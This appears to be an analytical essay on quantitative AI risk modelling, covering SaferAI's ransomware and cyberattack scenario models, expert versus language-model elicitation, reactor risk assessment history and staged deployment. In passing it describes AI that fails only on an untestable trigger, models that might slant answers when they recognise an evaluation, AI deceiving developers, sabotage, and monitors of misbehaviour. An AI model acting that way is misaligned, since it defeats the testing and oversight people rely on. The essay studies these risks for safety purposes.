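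A model could also fail only when it sees a sign that testers cannot fake, such as a message with a valid digital signature from someone outside the company, so it would never fail in a test, however many the developer ran. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could meet in use, then estimating the chance of catastrophe over that distribution. In principle, a calculation from the model's internals could make this estimate without anyone producing the signature. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested such calculations on trained models with more than four layers.

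## Scenario models of AI catastrophe

An AI model's failure rate, even if known exactly, is only one input to an estimate of harm. A scenario risk model adds the others. Analysts describe a path from an AI capability to damage, put a number on each step, and multiply the numbers or sample from ranges around them.

SaferAI has published some of the most detailed examples. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each model,

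expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

### One ransomware scenario, step by step

The worked example concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The analysts began with a baseline in which AI gives the attackers no real help.

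The analysts estimated the number of groups from a chain of rough assumptions. They assumed that about 700 "affiliates" carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and that 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40 percent of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a flaw in public-facing software. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. For attempts per group, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the analysts settled on 200.

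The steps of the attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Nine of the steps have a real chance of failing:

| Step | Chance of success (plausible range) | Attacks still going, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% (25–90%) | 600 |
| Run malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 300 |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 210 |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% (70–95%) | 179 |
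| Spread to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 116 |
| Gather data | 90% (75–95%) | 104 |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% (80–100%) | 94 |
| Copy the data out | 85% (70–90%) | 80 |
| Encrypt the files | 80% (60–90%) | 64 |

An attack needs all nine, so its chance of success is 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, four-fifths of it for recovery and the rest for ransom. The total is

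10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year.

The analysts compared part of this with field data. Their figures imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for these ten groups. Scaled up to the 3,000 people they think work as affiliates, that makes $600 million, and the research firm Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is some evidence that the product is about right but little evidence that each factor is, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would give the same total. The factors are also not fully independent, because the analysts got the figure of 350 attempts by dividing an estimate of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of 10 percent.

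SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and given false reasons. The expert objected to all three, but this result is still consistent with a reviewer who catches only 37 percent of such errors.

### Nine experts and five imitations

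To add AI to the risk model, SaferAI used two benchmarks of hacking ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each factor, an expert considers five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the expert estimates how likely the criminals would be to complete the step with help from an AI model if that task were the hardest it could solve. These estimates link benchmark scores to damage, so an analyst can use a new AI model's scores to look up the risk it poses.

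Some of the links to benchmarks are weak. SaferAI tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of Cybench's puzzles involve cryptography, but it acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this on a single probability. The experts raised their estimate from 25 percent without AI to between 30 and 35 percent with the models of the time, but they disagreed widely. Modest changes like this compound over a long chain. If AI halved the chance of failure at each of the nine ransomware steps, the success rate would rise from 6.4 to 29 percent.

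For the full ransomware scenario, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates in two rounds under the IDEA protocol, with a discussion in between. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so SaferAI did not repeat it for the other eight scenarios. Instead, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, play five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

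The humans and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario. On the probabilities of the steps, the model's answers were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 percent lower, the product would be lower by a factor of 37. Murray and colleagues found that the humans expected a much larger rise in total damage than the model did, in places more than ten times larger.

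The close match on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups saw the same baseline figures, and a step that already succeeds 80 percent of the time leaves little room to disagree about how much AI could improve it. The language model sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, although its instructions said that this AI could solve the easier tasks too. The humans also made mistakes, with one giving a figure a third of the baseline and another giving the same answer for all five tasks.

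Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison cannot show which group was closer. Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also worry about circularity, because language models would be estimating the dangers of systems built the same way. They add that more capable models might recognise the purpose of the exercise and slant their answers.

### What the simulations produced

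SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each estimate and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, so that a pessimist's number of attackers goes with the same pessimist's success rates. The results for the ransomware scenario, using the language model's estimates, were:

| AI available to the criminals | Most likely damage per year | 90 percent range |
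|---|---|---|
| The best models of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $102 million baseline can't be compared directly with the other figures, because it is a product of most likely values and they are the peaks of simulated distributions. The $1 million difference between the baseline and the figure for the models of 2025 is therefore not a measure of the damage those models added. Average damage, which can be compared directly, was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because AI can already write personalised emails and research the people who receive them. No single factor drove the increases across all the scenarios.

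In the remaining two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the simulated damage fell. The language model's stated rationale was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the shape of the ranges it gave. Suppose a baseline has a most likely value of 10 attackers and a long upper tail that raises the average to 15. An estimator who also thinks 10 is most likely, but gives a narrow, symmetrical range, lowers the average to 10 without expecting any change. If the same happens to three factors that are multiplied together, their product falls by 70 percent.

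Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the steps is correct only if each probability already takes into account that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each succeeds against half of all companies. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5⁴, or 6 percent, of the time. Now suppose that half the companies have poor security, so that each step works 80 percent of the time, and half have good security, so that each works 20 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 percent, but the chance of completing all four is

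½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 21 percent,

more than three times as high. An attacker who gets through the first step has probably found a badly defended company, so the later steps are easier than average. An expert who allowed for this would give 50, 68, 76 and 79 percent for the four steps, and multiplying those gives the right answer.

SaferAI asked its experts to estimate each step's chance of success assuming that the previous step had succeeded, which is the right question but a hard one to answer. The baseline figures also draw partly on averages across companies, such as the share that use software to detect intruders. If all nine baseline figures were plain averages and the steps depended on one another completely, the attack would succeed as often as its hardest step, 50 percent of the time instead of 6.4 percent. The true rate is presumably much closer to 6.4 percent. Dependence can also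 lower the attack's chance of success, if an early step alerts the defenders.

Uncertainties about different steps can also be correlated. An AI model that is unexpectedly good at writing malware, for example, will probably also be good at hiding it. The attack succeeds 0.1 percent of the time if every step's probability is at the bottom of its plausible range, and 43 percent of the time if every one is at the top. A simulation that draws each probability separately almost never comes near either extreme, because high draws offset low ones. SaferAI's link to benchmark scores captures some of the correlation, since a higher score raises the probabilities of many steps together.

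Modelling the remaining connections directly takes a lot of work, because ten factors form 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra estimates may add more uncertainty than they remove. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

### A 12.8 percent chance of losing control

Independence matters even more in a June 2026 Monte Carlo estimate of the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The estimate covers six threats, such as an AI that improves itself or one that deceives its developers, each with two or three barriers. It multiplies the chance of each threat, typically between 5 and 30 percent, by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds the six results. The inputs come from published expert opinion. The median result is 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range of 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

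That range is far too narrow given how little anyone knows about the question. One survey that the study cites gave 10 to 80 percent. The simulation also draws each input separately, so high and low values cancel, which narrows the range. When the analyst moved all six threat probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top and left the barriers unchanged, the estimate rose from 8.2 to 17.9 percent, a span three times as wide as the published range.

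The barriers are unlikely to fail independently either. For a threat with a 20 percent chance of occurring and three barriers that each fail half the time, the chance that it occurs and gets past all three is 2.5 percent if the barriers fail independently and 10 percent if they always fail together. Techniques for keeping AI aligned with human intentions are a barrier against three of the six threats, so one flaw in them would weaken the defences against all three.

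The study also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 and concludes that safeguards would contain most of the harm if control were lost. However, its formula already multiplies severity by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control, so the score is low mostly because control would probably be kept. Dividing by that chance gives a severity of about 14 if control is lost, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six kinds of consequence.

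*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) avoids this kind of false precision. As Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude, using the formula

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

If those chances were 50, 10 and 1 percent, the result would be 1 in 2,000. An assessor using bands might report only that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Bands suit evidence on which experts differ by a factor of five, but they hide improvements within a band, such as a safeguard that cuts the risk to 1 in 8,000.

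### Fixed defences and missing scenarios

SaferAI's models hold defences constant while AI improves. In the ransomware example, if companies patched faster and halved attackers' chance of getting in, that would cancel out a doubling of any other factor. Murray and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for a year or two, but the assumption makes the models less useful for longer forecasts. The models also assume that criminals have full use of the AI. If safeguards kept three-quarters of them from getting any help, the added damage would be roughly a quarter as large.

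Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative that includes defences as separate variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so they do not directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

SaferAI modelled only nine of the hundreds of possible combinations of its attacker, target and method categories. Its method also struggles with attacks that have never happened. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

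For this reason, the workshop's participants thought that many current models give lower bounds on the total risk. The models do leave out scenarios, but their individual estimates may be too high because they assume passive defenders and criminals with unrestricted AI. If all nine estimates are too high, their sum could exceed the true total even with many scenarios missing, so a regulator could not safely treat the sum as a minimum.

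Rare disasters are another gap. The ransomware model spreads its $102 million in expected yearly damage over about 128 successful attacks, none of them a catastrophe. California's SB 53 addresses events that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A 1 percent yearly chance of a single $20 billion attack would add $200 million to the expected damage, about twice the model's total. SaferAI asked its experts for ranges around an average, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to account for such extremes intuitively. They suggest modelling them separately.

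### Whether to ask about the steps or the total

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned the whole approach in an online exchange with the SaferAI authors. He suspected that experts would give better estimates if they were simply shown what an AI model could do and asked how much damage it would cause in a year. He argued that calculation contributes much to a risk estimate for a reactor because engineers know how the parts fit together. In cybercrime, the formula may leave out the considerations that determine the total.

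Suppose AI doubles the success rate of ransomware attacks. Under SaferAI's formula, damage doubles. But if higher profits also triple the number of attacking groups, damage rises sixfold, and if the losses lead companies to fix their software, it may hardly rise. Governments might also intervene, or defenders might use the same AI to find their own flaws first. An expert who estimates total damage can consider all these responses. SaferAI's experts could allow for new groups when they estimated the number of attackers, but each answer concerned one factor, and the formula has no term for government intervention in response to growing losses.

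SaferAI replied that experts had told it narrow questions were easier to answer and to agree on. It also cited older research in which breaking up a question improved the estimates. Its best argument is that a total can hide disagreement. Two experts might both forecast $1 billion in damage, one expecting 10,000 attacks at $100,000 each and the other expecting ten at $100 million each. The first forecast is a reason to help small companies, and the second to protect a few critical ones. Estimating the factors separately makes the disagreement obvious and lets a government see which step to make harder.

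Roger was unimpressed by the agreement on narrow questions. He said that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the structure of the model. Using only their answers about the steps then hides that disagreement behind a structure the organisers chose. Murray and colleagues support part of this in their own paper on method, where they acknowledge that experts who answer detailed questions may each imagine a different kind of attack, so that the combined figure matches no coherent scenario.

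Roger has the stronger case on the size of the total. The paper on the step-by-step approach says it is unclear whether the gain from asking easier questions remains once the answers are combined. The approach does explain where an estimate comes from, which a total alone cannot, although Roger would also ask experts for their reasoning. To compare the two methods, experts could forecast next year's ransom payments both directly and through the steps, and analysts could see which forecast came closer.

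### Several models and partial checks

The workshop's participants expected the field to need several risk models. A model built to show whether a danger has crossed a legal limit may be a poor guide to which safeguard works best. Jackson and colleagues also recommend comparing models built on different assumptions. They would find it useful if two models ranked three safeguards in the same order, even if one put the annual damage at $100 million and the other at $1 billion. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption, as the oil-price models of 1980 did. Two models that assume fixed defences could both overrate the same safeguard.

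The workshop did not settle how to validate a model of disasters that have not happened. As a partial substitute, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking how much the result changes when an input is varied, and whether the most important factors keep the same ranking when different experts are used. These checks can expose an unreliable model, but a model that passes them may still be consistently wrong. They also propose validating the model one part at a time.

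For cyberattacks, at least, simulated estimates can be compared with real outcomes. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show none, the modelers will know to re-examine it. Smaller effects would be hard to detect. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose from $1.8 million in 2023 to about $2.8 million in 2024, then fell to $1.5 million in 2025. With changes this large from year to year, an increase of a third due to AI could easily go unnoticed. The simulated range of $9 million to $1.7 billion is also so wide that few outcomes would contradict it. When SaferAI presented the models for public criticism in 2026, it said that it had not yet validated them against real incidents but planned to.

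### What incident records leave out

Analysts could test each step of a model against records of attacks, including those that failed halfway. Under SaferAI's baseline, 600 of every 1,000 attempts to exploit a known flaw should get into the network, 300 should run code and 64 should finish. A few hundred well-documented attempts would show whether those proportions were roughly right. Records from later years could show which steps AI had made easier. The failed attempts would also be precursors, like the near misses that reactor analysts score.

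Existing records rarely allow this. Public collections such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker show that an incident happened, but according to Jackson and colleagues they often lack detail about what the AI did or which tools the people involved used. Databases of software flaws typically do not record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources have confirmed it. Estimates of the damage from the same kind of incident also vary widely between sources.

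The missing cases differ systematically from the reported ones. Criminals mostly publicise their successes, victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and unnoticed intrusions go unreported. Developers have reasons to publish only the misuse they stopped. An analyst who counted the public reports could therefore overestimate how often attacks succeed or how often developers catch them, depending on who wrote the reports.

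Researchers could work out from reactor operators' reports which safeguards had failed and which remained. An entry recording that a chatbot helped someone write malware gives an analyst much less information. To score it as a precursor, the analyst would need to know how far the attack got, what stopped it, and whether the attacker could have managed without the AI.

That last question is becoming harder to answer. SaferAI took its baseline mostly from data gathered before criminals used AI widely. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, Jackson and colleagues expect attacks made without it to become hard to identify, which would leave researchers nothing to compare AI-assisted attacks with. They may then have to recruit volunteers and measure how much better they perform a task with AI than without it. Such trials can cover a laboratory exercise or a practice network, but not a state espionage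 operation.

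## What an unvalidated model may be used to decide

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures from its cyberattack models, which it has not yet validated. In the 1970s, the NRC also could not confirm the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of core melts, because no accident record was long enough. The agency eventually stopped endorsing the study's estimate of total risk but kept the method, and told its staff which decisions the calculations could support.

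### The Lewis review and the NRC's withdrawal

When the NRC published the study in 1975, it said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the study's executive summary. In 1977 the agency appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis.

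Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method of fault trees and event trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The trees, they wrote, are just a way of applying logic. They criticized how Rasmussen's team had filled them in, with too little data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. The team had probably overstated the risk by giving operators too little credit for improvising, and understated it by leaving out some ways a reactor could fail. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the error bars were too narrow, and could not say by how much.

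One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. By contrast, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consultants Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst almost four times too low. But it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

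In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It also supported wider use of PRA in its decisions in the same statement. That day the agency's secretary, Samuel Chilk, sent staff a memo, *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), that allowed them to rank accident paths and compare designs if they took the reviewers' criticisms into account. They could estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. They were never to use the study's probabilities as "the principal basis for any regulatory decision".

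### After Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting small leaks, operational disturbances and human error, all of which Rasmussen's study had ranked as important. The accident involved all three, which was good evidence that the study had identified the right weaknesses, but it did not restore confidence in the study's estimate of total risk.

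The method gained standing over the following years. Siu and colleagues recount that by the early 1980s the NRC was considering risk arguments from owners who wanted to keep equipment out of service for longer. In 1985 it used the industry's own PRAs in deciding to let the Indian Point plants near New York keep running. PRAs had also shown that a complete loss of AC power was a major danger, and in 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to withstand one for a specified time. A 1995 policy statement encouraged using PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed.

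### Risk-informed regulation

The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that it never bases a decision on a risk estimate alone. Its main guide, Regulatory Guide 1.174, dates from 1998 and covers changes an owner wants to make to a plant's licensed design or operation. The owner calculates how much the change would add to the core damage frequency. The plant must still comply with the regulations, keep adequate safety margins and have several layers of defence. After the change, the owner must monitor the plant to check that the assumptions in the analysis still hold.

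The guide treats an increase of less than 1 in a million per year as very small. The NRC will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and it normally rejects larger increases. The NRC compares the mean of the estimate with these limits. Its advisory committee on reactor safety recommended making the PRA realistic and adding caution only when making the decision, because combining many cautious assumptions can mislead the people who use the result.

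The invented plant with two emergency pumps shows how such a calculation works. With both pumps available, its path to core damage has a frequency of 1 in 10 million per year. While one pump is away for repair, the other fails on 1 start in 1,000, and the frequency rises to 1 in a million. If the owner wants 11 more days of repairs a year, the increase is

11/365 × (1/1,000,000 − 1/10,000,000) ≈ 1 in 37 million per year,

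which is far below the limit. But this assumes that the operators fail to cool the core by other means only one time in a hundred. If a faulty gauge makes that one time in two, the increase is fifty times larger, or about 1 in 740,000, and is no longer very small. The *ratio* between the two frequencies is still ten, because the operators' error rate multiplies both. An error that cancels when an analyst divides one risk by another can remain when the analyst subtracts them.

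The other requirements protect against errors like this one. A rule requiring several independent ways to cool a plant's core, for example, does not depend on any estimate of how often operators fail.

### Four uses, from least to most demanding

A risk model can help people find weak points, rank possible fixes, compare two versions of a system, or show that the total risk is below a limit. Each use requires more accuracy than the one before.

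A model needs the least validation when it is used to find weak points. In Rasmussen's study, the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve. According to Lewis and colleagues, engineers had dealt with it in the affected reactors by 1978. The valve was worth fixing whether the study's overall estimate was right or ten times too high. If a model exaggerates a weakness, engineers may do some unnecessary work. Omissions are more serious, because analysts can't find a weak point on a path that the model leaves out.

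An invented AI example shows what happens with the other three uses. A scenario model puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 6 in a million from cyberattacks and 4 in a million from sabotage by the AI itself. Fix A would halve the first risk and fix B the second. A new version of the AI refuses more hacking requests, which also halves the first risk, so its total is 7 in a million instead of 10. The limit is 20 in a million. The table shows what the correct decisions would be if the model contained various errors:

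| Error in the risk model | Better fix for the old version | Safer version | New version's true risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | New | 7 (below the limit) |
| Both risks are five times too low | A | New | 35 (above) |
| Only the sabotage risk is ten times too low | B | New | 43 (above) |
| The new version can make payments, adding an omitted risk of 5 in a million | A | Old | 12 (below) |

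The fivefold error cancels when the developer ranks the fixes or compares the versions, because it affects all the estimates equally. It would not cancel if the developer asked whether fix A was worth its cost. The NRC asks the same question about a new safety requirement when it converts the expected reduction in radiation dose into money and compares that with the cost.

An error in the estimate for one failure path can reverse the ranking of fixes. It matters less when comparing two versions of a system that share that path. But the errors are most likely to differ between versions in the parts that changed, and those parts have the shortest track record. Both 737 MAX crashes, for example, involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added to compensate for the aircraft's larger engines. Similarly, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model depends on its monitor catching the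 same share of misbehaviour in both.

When a developer claims that the total risk is below a limit, no error reliably cancels. An omitted path, a wrong equation and a bad estimate of the number of attackers all affect the estimated total, though some errors may offset one another by luck. Von Hippel doubted this use of a model, and Chilk demanded adequate data for it.

### Adding a margin to an AI estimate

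The old version in the example has an estimated risk of 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 per year, from known paths. A developer who wanted to allow for omitted paths could borrow the margins that Benjamin and colleagues derived mainly from space launches. A margin of 4 adds four times the known risk:

1/100,000 × (1 + 4) = 1 in 20,000 per year.

With a margin of 9, their highest, the total is 1 in 10,000.

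Adding a term for the chance that the whole analysis is unsound, as Ord and colleagues proposed for safety reports, could matter more than either margin. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) also argues that risk estimates should include this doubt, and cites the 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where earlier assessments were badly wrong.

If the AI analysis has a 5 percent chance of being unsound, and the yearly risk would then be 1 in 100, this term alone is 1 in 2,000. That is five times the total with the largest margin. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need grounds to believe that the risk is below 1 in 500 even if the analysis is worthless. Such grounds have to come from outside the model, for example from strict limits on what the AI can do. (Adding both the margin and this term would count some omissions twice.)

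### Whether the margins suit AI

The best reason to use a margin is that leaving it out implies that the model omits nothing. Many AI developers also work with new technology and under strong pressure to release quickly, conditions that Benjamin and colleagues associate with a margin of 4 or more.

Benjamin and colleagues account for unknown risk by multiplying the known risk, instead of adding a fixed amount, because fixing a known danger often reduces unknown ones too. After the loss of *Columbia*, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle's surface in orbit for damage from foam, and this also protected against damage from tiny meteoroids. Some AI safeguards work the same way. For example, removing an agent's permission to delete files prevents deletions whatever their cause. But if a developer blocks only one phrase that attackers use, the known risk falls while the unknown risk hardly changes,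 so a margin proportional to the known risk becomes too small.

Rapid redesign is a larger problem. Benjamin and colleagues drop the margin only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off, but a developer may replace an AI model before its risk levels off. The threshold of 125 uses was also plainly not meant for conversations, since an AI model can pass that number within seconds of release. Nobody has worked out how many conversations are equivalent to a rocket launch.

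Unlike rocket faults, AI failures can also come from attackers, who deliberately search for methods the developer has not thought of and share the ones that work. The unknown risk could therefore grow after release, whereas in the launch programmes it fell as engineers fixed each fault.

Copies of an AI model also share their faults. One launch failure destroyed one vehicle, but a phrase that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat every copy's, so thousands of failures could happen on the same day. The ratios from launch records do not measure how much damage those failures would do together.

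These objections mostly suggest that margins of 4 to 9 are too low for AI, so the margins are more useful for rejecting a claim than for proving one. If a developer's limit is 1 in 50,000, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 fails even with a margin of 4, which raises it to 1 in 25,000. An estimate that passes with a margin of 9 may still be wrong for reasons that launch records do not cover.

### Earning the next stage of deployment

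A developer can also limit the first deployment and use its record to justify a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, put this common practice into mathematical form. They seek enough confidence in a driverless car's safety to allow the next, limited period of use, rather than proof that the car is safe for its whole working life. They then recalculate that confidence from the car's record.

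The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, assessors must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the data. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that standard choices meant to express ignorance can add unjustified assumptions and make the result dangerously optimistic. In the conservative version, assessors state only what they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the risk is negligible, and then calculate the most pessimistic result consistent with that statement.

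Suppose an AI agent has completed n tasks without a serious accident, and the developer wants to allow n more. In the worst case, the remaining 10 percent of the probability falls on a failure rate low enough for the agent to have survived so far but high enough to cause an accident soon. The worst such rate is about 0.7/n, which gives a 49 percent chance of surviving the first n tasks and a 51 percent chance of an accident in the next n. By Bayes' theorem,

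P(accident in the next n tasks) ≤ (0.1 × 0.49 × 0.51) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) ≈ 2.6 percent.

An observer who began with no opinion would put this chance at 50 percent, so most of the reassurance comes from the developer's confidence before deployment. A smaller next stage is safer. If it is a tenth as large as the record so far, the bound falls to about 0.4 percent.

A 2.6 percent chance may be acceptable if the accident is a deleted database that the developer can restore, but it is far too high for a catastrophe. To keep the bound at 1 in 100,000 each time the record doubles, the developer would have to start out about 99.996 percent sure that the risk is negligible. Staged deployment is therefore a good way to manage accidents that a company can survive and learn from, but it can't replace prior evidence about catastrophic ones.

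Prior confidence has to come from how the developer built the system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for relying too heavily on not finding problems at release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one step. AI developers have less evidence of this kind because training produces a system whose internal workings they do not fully understand.

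### When the model changes

The calculation also assumes that the next stage resembles the last. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a fairly mild change, in which the same driverless car in the same city goes from winter to summer driving. The assessor in the example is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

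Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as a new AI model, for future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a new version of a driverless car that the assessor is 80 percent confident is safer than the old one. Although the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, the new one may still need a great deal of testing to support a very strong safety claim, because the old record cannot remove the 20 percent doubt that the new version is safer. Koopman and Wagner point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that repeating a full road trial before every software update is probably unaffordable. AI developers also release updates often.

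Restarting the count of clean tests after each repair can overstate a program's reliability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an older result by Littlewood and Wright, who recommend keeping the failure on the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing. Suppose a program fails its tenth test, and the assessor began with no opinion about its failure rate. The program then needs about 1,000 clean tests to bring the estimated rate down to 1 in 1,000 if the count restarts, but about 1,990 if the failure stays on the record.

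A long clean record can also mislead if the tests resemble one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if an assessor allows for this possibility, conservative confidence rises with the first clean results but can eventually fall as more arrive. One explanation is that a very long run of successes may mean only that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions. A million copies of an AI agent doing similar office work could produce such a record.

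### What the EU asks of AI risk models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for risk modelling and risk estimation for the most advanced models. Jackson and colleagues note that Measure 3.3 requires "state of the art" modelling methods without defining them, and that there is no consensus on which methods qualify.

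Developers may express a risk estimate under the Code as a score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, and they do not have to give a probability of catastrophe. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as levels of model capability, and must apply them with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment. The Code does not specify the size of that margin.

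Touzet and colleagues outline a stricter system in which independent experts would audit developers' risk models and regulators would compare the results with fixed limits before allowing deployment. This is the most demanding of the four uses, and SaferAI's own cyberattack models are not ready for it. The system would also require non-probabilistic guarantees against the worst outcomes, although Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to provide because current AI is opaque.

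A regulator could begin with something closer to Chilk's memo. It could require developers to use their models to find weak points and rank safeguards, and it could accept comparisons between versions if the developer separately tests whatever has changed. It could then accept claims about absolute risk only for harms common enough to check against incident records.
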